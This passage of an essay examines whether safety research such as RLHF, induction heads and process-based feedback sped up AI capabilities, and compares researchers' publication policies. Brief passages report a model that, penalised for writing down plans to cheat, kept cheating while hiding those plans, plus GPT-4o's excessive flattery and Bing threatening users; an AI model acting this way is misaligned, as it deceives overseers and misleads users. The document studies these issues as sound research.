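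Companies could also share results with each other without publishing them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up in 2023, announced an agreement in March 2025 under which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft would exchange information on threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. From what is public, the agreement doesn't seem to cover techniques for making models safer, and it is unclear whether anyone can enforce it. One reader wanted to know how many staff the Forum had and whom they answered to before calling it a solution. Sharing a result like the steering method this way would also give these companies a head start.

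## What past safety results did to capabilities

RLHF, induction heads and process-based feedback all came at least partly from safety research, and people have since linked each to more capable or more marketable AI. Enough time has passed to compare those claims with what developers later built, and to check whether anyone could have foreseen the results' effect on capabilities.

### Evidence that a safety result advanced capabilities

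If the designers of a more capable model say that a safety paper gave them an idea, we can infer that they read it. But crediting a paper is easy, and they might have found the same idea elsewhere a month later. A lack of credit is even weaker evidence that a paper had no effect, because companies rarely publish how they train their best models.

A stricter standard is whether leading developers still use a technique in their largest models years later, because many techniques help small models but stop helping as models grow. Continued use doesn't show where the developers got the idea, however, and several fields may have contributed to it.

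A safety result's counterfactual effect on capabilities depends on how long others would have taken to discover it independently. That delay is the hardest thing to observe, since nobody needs to rediscover a published result. The best available evidence is earlier work on the same problem and rival methods that achieved the same effect, though a rival team's method doesn't count as independent if the team hired the original researchers.

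### RLHF: from a backflip to ChatGPT

Christiano first wrote about the approach in 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align very capable AI was to have people judge its actions, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and train it on those judgements. Most researchers he talked to thought human feedback was too expensive for this. He wanted to show that it was practical, then work on the harder problem of supervising systems whose work people can't judge without help.

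In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. People compared pairs of short video clips and chose the one that looked more like a backflip, and about 900 choices were enough. A prototype with a language model that year looked unpromising, and OpenAI didn't finish its first full RLHF project on language models until 2019. Other staff later used the method to make InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that followed instructions, which OpenAI released in early 2022. Human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

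ChatGPT followed in November 2022, and RLHF became a standard part of training chat models, including GPT-4 and Claude. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, considers RLHF crucial to ChatGPT's launch because it made the chatbot polite enough for users, governments and the media. He adds that ChatGPT's success helped start a race to build superintelligence. People still disagree about how much RLHF sped up these developments.

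Christiano's guess of a few days, from his 2023 essay, covered only his own contribution. He thought he might have been among the hundred people who did most to accelerate AI in those years, but not among the top ten. In the discussion below the essay, he estimated that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. One critic put the effect at 8 to 16 weeks, arguing that the money ChatGPT attracted went more directly into AGI than most AI investment did, and that there was a small chance it had made the race between companies much worse. The critic attributed at least half of that effect, or 4 to 8 weeks, to RLHF.

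At Christiano's guessed exchange rate of ten months of safety research for each month of capabilities research, a three-day acceleration would cancel about a month of safety research, and the critic's 4 to 8 weeks would cancel 40 to 80 weeks. RLHF could plausibly have been worth a month of safety research, but it is much harder to show that it was worth a year. The two sides had the same public facts, yet their estimates differed by a factor of ten or more.

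### Whether something else would have done the job

Christiano thought that training on examples of good answers would have worked nearly as well as RLHF, since an earlier OpenAI model trained that way was only modestly worse than its RLHF successor. He attributed ChatGPT's success largely to how easily anyone could talk to it. Conjecture used his essay as its example of the "someone else will do it" argument, which it calls dangerous.

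In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot insulted and threatened some of its users. Based on another commenter's guess, the critic believed that Microsoft had trained it on example conversations without RLHF. If so, the critic said, RLHF was what made a chatbot something a company could sell. Another participant noticed that Bing kept repeating itself, which even older models without RLHF didn't do, and concluded that Microsoft had simply trained it badly. Nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained the chatbot, so the episode can't show whether a lack of RLHF caused its behavior.

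Evidence on independent discovery is also weak. DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release. But the Sparrow paper's senior author, Geoffrey Irving, had started OpenAI's larger effort to apply RLHF to language models before he moved to DeepMind. Anthropic, which employed many former OpenAI staff, also had an assistant much like ChatGPT before ChatGPT's release. In both cases the method spread with people who already knew it, so neither shows how long a team without them would have needed.

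Anthropic used its assistant for research and attracted hardly any public attention. Christiano took this as a sign that people should object when a company generates hype, rather than when safety research makes products more viable. This is a fair point about responsibility, but a researcher who publishes a method can't choose which companies will use it or how much hype they will generate.

### What anyone could have known about RLHF

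In 2017, comparing RLHF's expected safety and capability gains would have favoured publishing it. The capability gain looked close to zero because the method had worked on robots and video games but had disappointed when tried on a language model. Christiano expected more ambitious methods to build on RLHF soon, so the safety gain looked large.

The estimate of the safety benefit was too high. Christiano later wrote that he had expected debate (in which AI systems argue before a human judge) and related methods to become interesting with models about a hundred times smaller than they needed. He considered this the best argument that the early work had achieved less than he had hoped, because researchers could have spent those years on something that worked at a smaller scale and taken up RLHF when it was needed. An author who overestimates how soon others can build on her result will also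 overestimate how many months of safety work it saves.

The critic may have correctly judged RLHF's effect on capabilities by 2021. The critic recalled arguing for two years that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling language models, and Christiano replying that companies would already be working on it if that were true. The critic admitted that this memory might be wrong. If it is right, studying in detail what kept chatbots off the market was a better way to foresee the effect than assuming that companies had already found every profitable idea.

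An author filling in an X-Risk Sheet would have had to tick the box for general goals, because its list includes helpfulness and carrying out clear instructions. This is less impressive because Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote the list in 2022, when InstructGPT already existed. In 2017, an author would have had to think of chatbots on her own when answering the sheet's devil's advocate question.

In something close to a before-and-after test, the InstructGPT team found that RLHF made the model worse on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation, until they mixed some of the original pretraining into the process. Someone checking only those benchmarks for capability gains would have been reassured to find a small loss. But raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 about 85% of the time. The benchmarks measured what the model could do when prompted skilfully,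 while customers cared more about how it responded to ordinary requests.

### Induction heads

An RLHF paper at least describes a way to change a model. The work on induction heads only described what existing models were doing.

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a text begins "Marta Kowalski arrived late" and later mentions "Marta" again. A model can guess that "Kowalski" comes next, even if it has never seen the name before, by using two attention heads in different layers:

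1. A head in an earlier layer copies information from each token to the one after it, so "Kowalski" now carries a note that "Marta" came before it.
2. At the second "Marta", a head in a later layer searches for a token that carries this note. It finds "Kowalski" and makes the model more likely to output it.

The head in the later layer is the induction head. It works for any pair of tokens, so it is a small general procedure rather than a memorised fact about names. A single-layer model can't do this because the later head uses the earlier head's output.

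*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later ones. This ability lets people teach a model a task by putting a few examples in the prompt. The Anthropic researchers tracked 34 models through training and ran more than 50,000 experiments in which they disabled individual heads. Induction heads appeared early in training, just as in-context learning suddenly improved. When the researchers changed the models' design so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted to match.

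In small models without the usual additional processing layers, disabling induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning, which the researchers considered strong causal evidence. For large models they had mainly correlations, and they described their case as preliminary and indirect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for safety, still presents induction heads as a case study, but notes that the mechanism is more complex in larger models, though the core principle is the same.

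Their motive was safety. They hoped that people who understood a model's internal structures could fix its problems more systematically. In-context learning makes it harder to predict how a model will behave after a long text, and a sudden change during training is worrying if dangerous abilities can also appear suddenly.

### What H3 took from the finding

In December 2022, nine months after the Anthropic paper, *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) introduced H3, a design intended as an alternative to attention. Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text takes about four times as much computation. State space models (SSMs) instead carry forward a fixed-size memory as they process text, and their computation grows only slightly faster than the text's length, but they were worse than attention at modelling language.

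Fu and colleagues used two artificial tasks to find out why. In the induction head task, a model sees a string of symbols that includes a special marker. When the marker appears again, the model has to recall the symbol that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model has to remember several pairs of symbols. They cited Olsson and colleagues for the idea that skills like these explain most in-context learning, a stronger claim than the original evidence supported. They took the associative recall task from a 2016 paper on neural network memory that was unrelated to safety.

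Existing SSMs did badly. One of them, Gated State Spaces (GSS), got 6.8% on the induction head task, where guessing gives 5%. Fu and colleagues concluded that SSMs couldn't remember what came after a particular token or compare tokens across a text, and they built H3 to do both. One part of H3 shifts its memory along by one place at each step, so the model has access to the token that came just before. The earlier head in the induction mechanism does much the same job. Another part stores information for the rest of the text, and multiplications between the two parts let H3 compare tokens.

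The table shows the results for models with about 125 million parameters, along with the task scores of smaller two-layer versions. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Design | Induction head task (%) | Perplexity on web text | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSS | 6.8 | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
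| Transformer (attention throughout) | 100.0 | 20.6 | not applicable |

Without any attention, H3 closed 3.0 points of the 3.4-point gap between GSS and the transformer, and the diagnosis based on induction heads plausibly contributed to this large improvement. But the result that attracted the most notice was that a hybrid of H3 and two attention layers beat the transformer by 1.0 points. The GSS hybrid had already beaten it by 0.8, even though GSS could barely do the induction head task, so the new design accounts for only 0.2 points of the H3 hybrid's lead.

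Fu and colleagues also trained hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters. The largest had a perplexity of 5.4 on a large text dataset, compared with 5.7 for a transformer of the same size. A 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a comparable transformer. Much of that speed came from properties SSMs already had and from new software for running them.

At all four sizes tested, the hybrids had a higher average score than the best transformer of similar size on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tests. With three worked examples, the lead was 5.8 points at 125 million parameters and 2.5, 1.8 and 2.5 points at the three larger sizes. Without examples, it ranged from 1.3 to 3.6 points, with no steady trend. The models did not all have the same training data, so the design may not explain the whole lead, and even the largest hybrid was far smaller than GPT-3.

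### Chan's reply, and what happened next

H3 alarmed some safety researchers. The forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* presented it as the first real example of a worry that had been mostly theoretical. The post also cited the paper on Hyena, a successor to H3, which says the work "would not have been possible without" inspiring research on how transformers work, including the induction heads paper. The post described both designs as unlikely to become the state of the art or shorten timelines much, but treated the case as a reason to take the risks of publishing interpretability research more seriously.

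Lawrence Chan, who had proposed differential publishing with Hobbhahn, replied that authors had credited interpretability before, but their work had not contributed to state-of-the-art models. As far as he knew, these claims had led to no real advance, and certainly none that persisted with scaling. He linked this to the "bitter lesson", Rich Sutton's observation that simple methods with more computation tend to beat clever designs. But he didn't conclude that everything was safe to publish, because the rare advance that does last could have a very large effect.

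His reply now looks weaker than it first did. In December 2023, Tri Dao, one of H3's lead authors, and Albert Gu published Mamba, whose basic building block is a simplified version of H3's. They also tested it on an induction head task. Large companies then built hybrid models that combine Mamba layers with attention layers. The 56-billion-parameter version of Nvidia's Nemotron-H (2025) has only 10 attention layers out of 118. IBM's Granite 4.0 (2025) has hybrid versions with nine Mamba layers for every attention layer. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 (2026) uses a different attention-like layer with a fixed-size memory in three-quarters of its layers.

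By contrast, the Chinese company MiniMax returned to full attention in October 2025, because the less compute-intensive form it had mostly used in its previous large model had done worse on complex reasoning at scale. The companies behind the strongest closed models don't publish their designs, so outsiders can't tell whether they use anything similar.

These designs have therefore persisted at scale, mostly because they make models cheaper to run on long texts. My best estimate is that the work on induction heads sped up this one family of designs by weeks or months, and AI as a whole by far less. Researchers had been improving SSMs for years, the 2016 recall task would have exposed much of the same weakness, and the value of keeping a few attention layers was apparent from GSS.

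Olsson and colleagues could not have foreseen this with a before-and-after test, which would have had nothing to measure because they studied existing models and altered them only to learn how they worked. Their best chance was the sheet's question about devil's advocacy. A good answer would have been that describing what attention does well tells people what a replacement must do. Someone who designed new architectures might have thought of that, but an interpretability researcher could easily have missed it. The calculation of relative progress would have favoured publication, which still looks like the right decision, because the finding gave safety researchers an example to follow and had no obvious use in products.

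### Other interpretability work that improved models

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, argues that interpretability has improved models much more often than people think. He cites H3 and BASED, a later design from Stanford, as products of the work on induction heads. He also cites two researchers who, in 2013, found a better image classifier by using a new way of visualising what a classifier responds to.

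Some of the most widely used improvements came from studying attention. Researchers noticed that many attention heads put most of their weight on the first token of a text, whatever that token is, apparently because a head must put its weight somewhere even when no token is useful to it. They called these tokens attention sinks. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, give each head a learned way to attend to nothing, which OpenAI compared to attention sinks. Researchers also found that image models were using some patches of plain background for internal computation, so they added a few blank tokens, called registers, for that purpose.

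Potts answers the bitter lesson with the example of positional encodings, which tell a model the order of its tokens. Early encodings gave each position its own fixed label and worked badly on long texts. Researchers studied why and devised better ones, which helped make today's very long prompts possible. Potts thinks scaling up the old encodings wouldn't have been enough. His example is a good reply to the claim that understanding never produces lasting gains, and Chan himself listed positional encodings among the exceptions when asked.

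But Potts defines interpretability broadly. He includes informal analysis based on intuition and trial and error, and by that standard nearly all careful engineering qualifies. Most of his examples also began as ordinary machine learning research, so they are good evidence that understanding a network can make it better, but only a little evidence that safety researchers have done this with the methods they favour.

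More recent work comes closer to deliberately improving capabilities. In early 2026 Goodfire reported that it had cut a language model's false claims by about half. It read signals inside the model that indicated whether a claim was likely to be invented, and used them as the reward in further training. This is the company's own result, but it closely resembles the case of the researcher with the steering method. A model that invents fewer facts is easier to sell, whether or not its exam scores change.

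The evidence of safety benefits is weak too. Potts admits that he has no example of interpretability making AI safer. When a version of GPT-4o began to flatter users excessively in 2025, people noticed it from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later training and the standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used an analysis of the model's internals. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* had similarly complained that people reassured themselves with the lack of lasting capability gains and forgot that interpretability had produced just as few gains in alignment. The commenter's one exception was activation additions, a form of steering that came out of an attempt to understand what models value.

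The field's record suggests that interpretability research can be useful for capabilities, so it isn't automatically harmless. A paper that explains a general mechanism, such as attention, has a realistic chance of improving somebody's model design within a year or two. A paper about where a model represents honesty has fewer uses outside safety, although the better its method works, the more products will include it.

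### Process-based feedback

When OpenAI first used RLHF, people rated finished answers. With process-based feedback, a person or another model rates each step of the reasoning. The safety argument is that this could help people supervise AI that knows more than they do. If an AI system proposes a 20-year plan for a country's electricity grid, nobody can wait 20 years to rate the result, and a system that learns from results may find ways to make them look better than they are. People may still be able to check the plan one step at a time.

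Christiano had earlier proposed breaking hard questions into smaller ones that people could judge. In 2022 the research organisation Ought argued on safety grounds that developers should supervise how a system reaches its answers instead of rewarding outcomes. Mathematics was convenient for testing this because the answers are easy to check and researchers can see what supervising the steps adds.

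In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on final answers with feedback on reasoning steps, using school-level word problems. Feedback on final answers alone led to about as many correct answers and needed less labelling. But models often reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, and preventing this required feedback on steps or a reward model that imitated it. The team's best method reduced the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning from 14.0%, the previous best, to 3.4%. This was close to improving safety while leaving capabilities about the same.

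A year later, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI got a different result with harder competition problems. They paid people to label about 800,000 steps as correct or not, and trained a reward model on the labels. For each new problem, a language model wrote up to 1,860 solutions, and the reward model chose one. It scored a solution by multiplying its estimates that each step was correct:

score = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

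For example, a ten-step solution with an estimate of 98% for every step scores about 82%. If one estimate falls to 30%, the score drops to 25%, so one doubtful step is enough to give a solution a low score. A reward model trained only on final answers has to infer which step went wrong.

With feedback on steps, the system solved 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% with feedback on final answers and 69.6% when taking the most common answer. Lightman and colleagues welcomed the gain because it gave developers a reason to adopt the method, unlike safety methods that make a model perform worse. They hoped that developers who adopted it would get the safety benefit too.

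### How much reasoning models owe to it

Over the next year, other groups made the method cheaper. One approach replaced human labels with automatic ratings. It had a model finish a solution many times from a given step, and rated the step by how often the model reached the right answer. In February 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that rewarding individual steps worked somewhat better than rewarding final answers in training a mathematics model. At that point, a safety idea seemed about to become a central part of AI reasoning.

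DeepSeek tried and dropped reward models that rate each step of reasoning. Its report on DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, lists them among its unsuccessful attempts. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step and to judge whether one was correct, and the model being trained learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. A simple program that checked final answers worked better. Trained with rewards for correct answers and for using the right format, an experimental version called R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on a difficult mathematics competition. It learned to write long chains of reasoning without anyone rating the steps.

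OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, is harder to judge because OpenAI hasn't published how it trained the model. Lightman and Karl Cobbe, who both co-wrote the 2023 paper, were among o1's main contributors. Their experience with step-by-step reasoning probably helped, but their involvement doesn't show that o1 learned from feedback on individual steps. The paper's most widely used product may be its set of 500 test problems, which became a standard benchmark for reasoning models and which DeepSeek used to evaluate R1.

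Developers returned to checking the reasoning for problems where a correct final answer isn't enough. A mathematical proof, for example, can end with the right statement and still be wrong in the middle. In November 2025 DeepSeek described a model that learned to write proofs with help from a second model that looked for errors. The proof-writing model reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. This method is closer to the original idea, but developers probably didn't need AI safety research to think of it, because mathematicians have always checked proofs line by line.

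Based on public information, process-based feedback contributed modestly to reasoning models. It encouraged people to work on long chains of reasoning, and it supplied data and a test. But the training recipe that other developers copied in 2025 rewards outcomes rather than individual reasoning steps.

Feedback on reasoning steps also looks less likely to keep a model's reasoning honest than it did in 2023. In March 2025 OpenAI researchers found that when they penalised a model for writing down plans to cheat, it often kept cheating but stopped writing down the plans. Many safety researchers now prefer developers not to reward or punish what a model writes while it reasons, so that people can still check the reasoning for signs of trouble. Rating steps as mathematically correct is less risky than punishing bad intentions.

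An author filling in the X-Risk Sheet for the 2023 paper would have ticked all four boxes. Mathematics is a task that capabilities researchers study, reasoning is on the list of general goals, education strongly predicts mathematical skill in people, and the safety benefit came with better performance. The before-and-after test would also have shown an advance in capabilities, with a gain of 5.8 points over feedback on final answers. On the easier problems DeepMind used a year earlier, the same test would have shown almost no gain in accuracy. The calculation of relative progress would have depended on whether the method was about to become the main way of training models to reason, and in 2023 one could reasonably have believed that it was.

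InstructGPT did far more than this paper to speed up the commercial development of AI, but a reviewer who relied on benchmark scores would have had a much stronger reason to delay this paper.

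## Where researchers draw the line, and why they disagree

Researchers who know what happened with RLHF and induction heads still disagree about what to publish. When Hobbhahn and Chan collected opinions from alignment researchers in 2023, some wanted to publish almost all interpretability work and others wanted to start building private channels. The wider debate is mostly about four policies: avoid capability gains, accept them if the safety gain is large enough, publish nearly everything, or keep ideas about AI private by default.

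### Avoiding capability gains

Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety researchers to keep capability externalities as small as possible. Their main reason is that capabilities research isn't neglected. Companies already pay many people to make models more capable, so a safety researcher who joins them adds little and has less time for problems that hardly anyone studies.

Dan Hendrycks gave a further reason in an online discussion with Paul Christiano, soon after ChatGPT's release. He agreed that the aim is to improve safety relative to capabilities, but he didn't want researchers to estimate that balance for each project. The estimates are uncertain, people who like a project will find reasons to do it, and competition rewards more capable models. A rule against measurable capability gains is harder to bend. Similarly, few people would replace speed limits with each driver's own judgment of a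 safe speed. Such a rule also works for a large field, because a newcomer can test a model's capabilities before and after applying her method but can't estimate how the method affects when AGI arrives.

Christiano objected that useful safety work rarely passes this test. He argued that companies hold back many products because models are unreliable or confidently say false things, so robustness and honesty research that works in practice will make AI more valuable. Hendrycks replied that commercial value is different from general capability, and that extra sales pose very little danger compared with direct capabilities work. He added that if researchers had to avoid everything that might attract investment, they would also have to stop talking about catastrophic risk, since that draws attention to AI.

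RLHF is a hard case for this reply. Hendrycks himself thought that InstructGPT had made ChatGPT arrive sooner and drawn billions of dollars into AGI projects. Its gains were much clearer in how much people liked the product than in benchmark scores. His rule does cover RLHF, because it counts helpfulness as a general capability, but helpfulness is nearly the same as commercial value.

### Accepting some capability gain

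In the same discussion, Christiano called it a bad idea to avoid all safety work that improves capabilities. He thought researchers would give up realistic approaches to safety for small delays, and that this loss would far outweigh the benefit.

He compared two projects, counting progress in units that take about the same labour to discover. One produces 1 unit of safety and no capabilities. The other produces 10 units of safety and 1 of capabilities. The first has the better ratio, but Christiano preferred the second, because he would judge a project by

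value = safety progress − *X* × capabilities progress,

where *X* is an exchange rate. The second project is better whenever *X* is below 9.

He guesses that a month of capabilities progress does as much harm as ten months of safety progress do good. If *X* compared months of progress, that would make it 10 and favour the first project, but *X* compares units of labour. If the capabilities field is ten times as large as the safety field, a unit of labour moves it forward by only a tenth as much time. *X* is then about 10 × 1/10, or 1, and the second project scores 9 to the first project's 1.

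Christiano was, however, much more sympathetic to the view that safety researchers shouldn't build larger models sooner just to study the problems those models have. This is because work advances capabilities more when that is its purpose, and researchers can do the same easy research later, once others have built the models.

Hendrycks raised the main difficulty with this policy, which is that a researcher who chooses her own *X* can justify almost anything. Even with years of hindsight, informed people's estimates of how much RLHF had sped up AI differed by a factor of ten or more. Christiano answered that the discussion should be quantitative anyway, and that he hadn't seen a reasonable calculation that justified putting so much weight on externalities. A strict rule also produces errors, but they are harder to see because nobody counts the safety methods that researchers decided not to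 develop.

### Publishing nearly everything

One contributor to Hobbhahn and Chan's collection, who gave his name only as Richard, thought it "straightforwardly good" to publish almost all mechanistic interpretability work. He suspected that people who objected were following a moral rule against contributing to capabilities and hadn't estimated the consequences.

Neel Nanda worried about results that directly help capabilities, and gave induction heads as an example. But he thought trying to track indirect effects, such as someone later building on a basic insight, was too hard and paralysing. He also considered "do no harm" an unrealistically high standard, because he wanted interpretability to become a large field with many academics, including some who are excited about capabilities. He did think it was worth asking whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without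 improving anyone's understanding of models.

Nanda cared more about which projects people choose and what the field admires than about publication. He would be sad if interpretability researchers gained status mainly by making models better.

A mathematician at the University of Melbourne added that his colleagues were going to publish many machine learning papers anyway. If he persuaded some of them to work on interpretability, they would probably choose topics that also helped capabilities, but they would otherwise have written capabilities papers.

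Under some assumptions, a rough calculation supports this policy. Suppose safety researchers would work half as fast if they stopped publishing. Over 60 months, they would lose 30 months of progress. Christiano guessed that a safety field that ignored its side effects would speed up AI by less than 1%, so secrecy would delay dangerous AI by at most 0.6 months. Even if each month of delay were worth ten months of safety work, the delay would make up for only 6 of the 30 months lost.

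A reader of Hobbhahn and Chan's post thought that publication norms could change the speed of capabilities progress by about 10%. The delay would then be about 6 months, worth 60 months of safety work, and secrecy would clearly be the better choice. The two sides can therefore share the same method and values and still disagree because of this one number. The known cases fit the lower figure better, since neither H3 nor process-based feedback seems to have sped up AI as a whole by anything near 10%. But a few rare results may account for most of the harm, and the known cases may not include any of them.

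Another reader, James Payor, thought the work on transformer circuits was excellent but expected that publishing it had been quite harmful. Nanda replied that such work attracts researchers who then produce more good interpretability research. Payor answered that it also attracts people who want to improve architectures, and that their task is easier. He would rather recruit through invitation-only workshops.

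### Keeping ideas private

Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher, went much further in 2024. She asked people to share ideas and research about AI only in private with trusted alignment researchers, and to post nothing if they couldn't do that. She argued that most insights will help people trying to build superintelligence, aligned or not, more than people trying to build an aligned one, because the first goal is much easier and far more people, with far more money, are pursuing it.

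She also thought that a small mistake in applying an alignment method can produce a powerful system with the wrong goals, so a published method may help someone build a dangerous system even if the method itself is correct.

Leake anticipated several excuses for publishing. To researchers who say an idea is already public, she replied that ideas can be more or less public, and that nobody should spread a risky one even slightly further. To those who say their result is too minor to matter, she replied that its direction matters more than its size. She admitted that there was no infrastructure for sharing results privately and that secrecy would make alignment research harder. She still preferred secrecy to open publication, arguing that alignment requires more sequential work than capabilities research and so benefits more from extra time.

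She made an exception for some work on what goals an AI should have, rather than how to give it those goals. She thought research on decision theory and corrigibility (roughly, an AI's willingness to let people correct it) was generally good to publish, though an irresponsible company might misuse even that.

One reader objected that the best people can't do their best thinking in "paranoid secrecy". Another pointed out that newcomers can't establish themselves as researchers if they never publish. Leake replied that doing nothing is always an option, even if it isn't a satisfying one. She also described her aim more modestly than in the post, saying she wanted people to weigh whether to publish, because many did it by default.

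The request is reasonable, and agreeing to it doesn't require accepting Leake's conclusion. A result that worsens the margin between safety and dangerous AI does so even if the result is small. But this gives researchers a reason to withhold a result only once they know that it worsens the margin. Leake's case for presuming that nearly all research does so rests on her view of how hard alignment is.

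### One result under each policy

Suppose that with the steering method, the researcher's model lies under pressure on 30% of questions instead of 45%, and its exam score also rises by 3 points.

If she follows Hendrycks and Mazeika, she looks for a version without the exam gain. She might tune the method only on questions that the model already answers correctly when nobody pressures it. If it works, she publishes that version. If the two gains can't be separated, she moves on to another project.

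Under Christiano's policy, the researcher estimates both effects and counts each month that dangerous AI is brought closer as ten months of safety work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the method might save 0.5 months of safety work and bring dangerous AI 0.02 months closer. The harm equals 0.2 months of safety work, which is less than the benefit, so she publishes. If she thinks it brings dangerous AI 0.1 months closer, the harm equals a full month and she doesn't publish.

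Nanda would probably tell her to publish. He expected that using interpretability to make systems easier to steer would also boost capabilities, but he was still particularly interested in it, because researchers need practice to find out whether it works or only makes failures harder to notice. Leake would tell her to show it to a few people she trusts, or to nobody.

Changing the result shows more clearly where the policies differ:

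| What the researcher has found | Avoid capability gains | Accept them if safety gains more | Publish nearly everything | Private by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A theory of what goals an AI should have | Publish | Publish | Publish | Publish |
| A method that makes models more honest, with no other effect | Publish | Publish | Publish | Withhold |
| The same, but it also makes chatbots easier to sell | Publish | Publish if the estimate is favourable | Publish | Withhold |
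| A method that improves honesty and exam scores | Rework or withhold | Publish if the estimate is favourable | Publish | Withhold |
| A way to run models more cheaply, with no use for safety | Withhold | Withhold | Probably withhold | Withhold |

These are inferences from what each person wrote, and Nanda and Richard were discussing only interpretability. Nobody in the debate defends publishing the last result as safety work. The first three policies also treat the plain honesty method the same way, so they differ mostly on results that help both safety and capabilities. Leake disagrees even about the honesty method, because she doubts that a method can improve honesty without affecting anything else.

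### Why the same head count supports opposite conclusions

People who want to publish and people who want secrecy both point out that far fewer researchers work on safety than on capabilities. One reader of Hobbhahn and Chan's post thought this made publishing interpretability research very good for safety's progress relative to capabilities, while Leake drew the opposite conclusion.

Which of them is right depends on how a result helps its readers. The table assumes 300 safety researchers and 30,000 capabilities researchers, all of whom read the paper.

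| What the result does | Effect on safety research | Effect on capabilities research |
|---|---|---|
| Saves each field 300 person-months of work | 1 month saved | 0.01 months saved |
| Makes every reader 1% more productive | 1% faster | 1% faster |
| Gives each reader a 1 in 10,000 chance of making an important advance | 3% chance of an advance | 95% chance of an advance |

A finished experiment that others would have had to run belongs in the first row, because publishing it helps the small field much more than the large one. A software tool is closer to the second row, where the size of the fields makes no difference. A basic insight about how networks store information may belong in the third, where the number of people looking for a use for it matters. The real gap is smaller than the table suggests, since most capabilities researchers will never read the paper and several of them may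 find the same advance. The gap is still a reason to be more careful with basic insights than with experiments, whichever policy a researcher prefers.

### Whether the two kinds of usefulness can be separated

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, thought that current interpretability was safe to publish mainly because it wasn't good yet. He thought that someone who understood a network well enough to align it might be able to write a language model about as good as GPT-2 by hand, without training. That person would probably see how to build much better models, since people had found the current designs largely by guesswork. He expected an insight's usefulness for capabilities to be roughly proportional to its usefulness for alignment, and doubted that anyone could tell in advance which insights would favour one over the other.

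If he is right, avoiding capability gains works only while safety research is weak, and a researcher who insists on it will end up with results that don't help alignment much either. Bushnaq wanted people to set up confidentiality agreements early, even informal ones based on honour, so that they wouldn't have to do it when time was short. Soares's network, which would share its research only among members, is a more ambitious version of the same idea.

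Stephen Casper, another contributor to the collection, gave nearly opposite advice. He wrote that if work is too risky to publish, it may often be best not to do it, because secret work can still leak or inspire copies, and researchers can usually find something more robustly good to do. He allowed for exceptions, but wanted the risky work done by people who don't stand to profit from it. Nanda agreed that most research that could directly cause harm if published probably isn't worth doing.

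Casper could say this more easily because he thought safety and capabilities were more separable. He pointed out that many techniques for making a model interpretable, such as forcing its information through a narrow bottleneck, tend to make it perform worse. Safety benchmark results partly support him, since sycophancy got worse as models became more capable. But those benchmarks measure how models behave, and Bushnaq was talking about deep understanding that nobody yet had.

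Even if an insight's usefulness for capabilities is proportional to its usefulness for safety, that also doesn't settle whether to publish it. If every insight brings safety forward by two months for each month it brings capabilities forward, publishing still helps safety gain on capabilities. Nanda accepted that success in interpretability would probably help both, but wanted to publish anyway because he thought interpretability was far better on balance than most capabilities work. He and Bushnaq disagree mainly about how much a larger, open field would speed up safety work, and less about how closely the two kinds of usefulness are correlated.

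### How good safety researchers' ideas are

Keeping ideas secret matters only if they are valuable. Leake suggested that people who worry about alignment may be better at reasoning. If so, they already have more of the insights they need, and capabilities researchers gain more from reading their work. She later said that her argument requires only that safety researchers have reasonably good ideas.

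Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, thought she underestimated how hard it is to help capabilities. Leading researchers ignore most ideas they hear, because there are too many and every inventor is convinced their own idea is right. Knowing which ideas are correct is what's valuable, and that usually takes strong experimental evidence. On this view, a speculative forum post does very little to advance capabilities, and the danger begins when its author tests the idea on a large model and reports that it works.

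Lawrence Chan added that people outside the leading companies can't see how far ahead those companies are, so they tend to overrate the novelty of their own ideas. Someone who is too frightened to test an idea may keep overrating it. Chan also thought that researchers who deliberately test whether an insight improves training must know they are doing capabilities work.

The best argument on the other side is that a few ideas from safety researchers mattered. One participant in Christiano's discussion with Hendrycks thought some of the most valuable ideas in AI came from them, and gave human feedback as an example. Christiano answered that the field consistently overrates clever ideas compared with spending more on larger models. To the extent that safety-minded people had sped up AI, he thought they had done it almost entirely by correcting this mistake, especially when OpenAI trained GPT-3.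 GPT-3 was a deliberate capabilities project, so no rule about side effects would have covered it.

Two readers of Hobbhahn and Chan's post tried to turn the question into a bet. One put the odds at about four to one that, if good machine learning engineers listed the ten most useful things to read, none of the interpretability articles by Chris Olah of Anthropic would be among the ten most mentioned. The other would bet against this only at two to one in their own favour. The first reader therefore gave an Olah article roughly a 20% chance of making the list and the second gave it at least 33%, which is fairly close. A survey could settle the bet, though being useful to engineers isn't quite the same as speeding up AI.

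### How soon others would find the result

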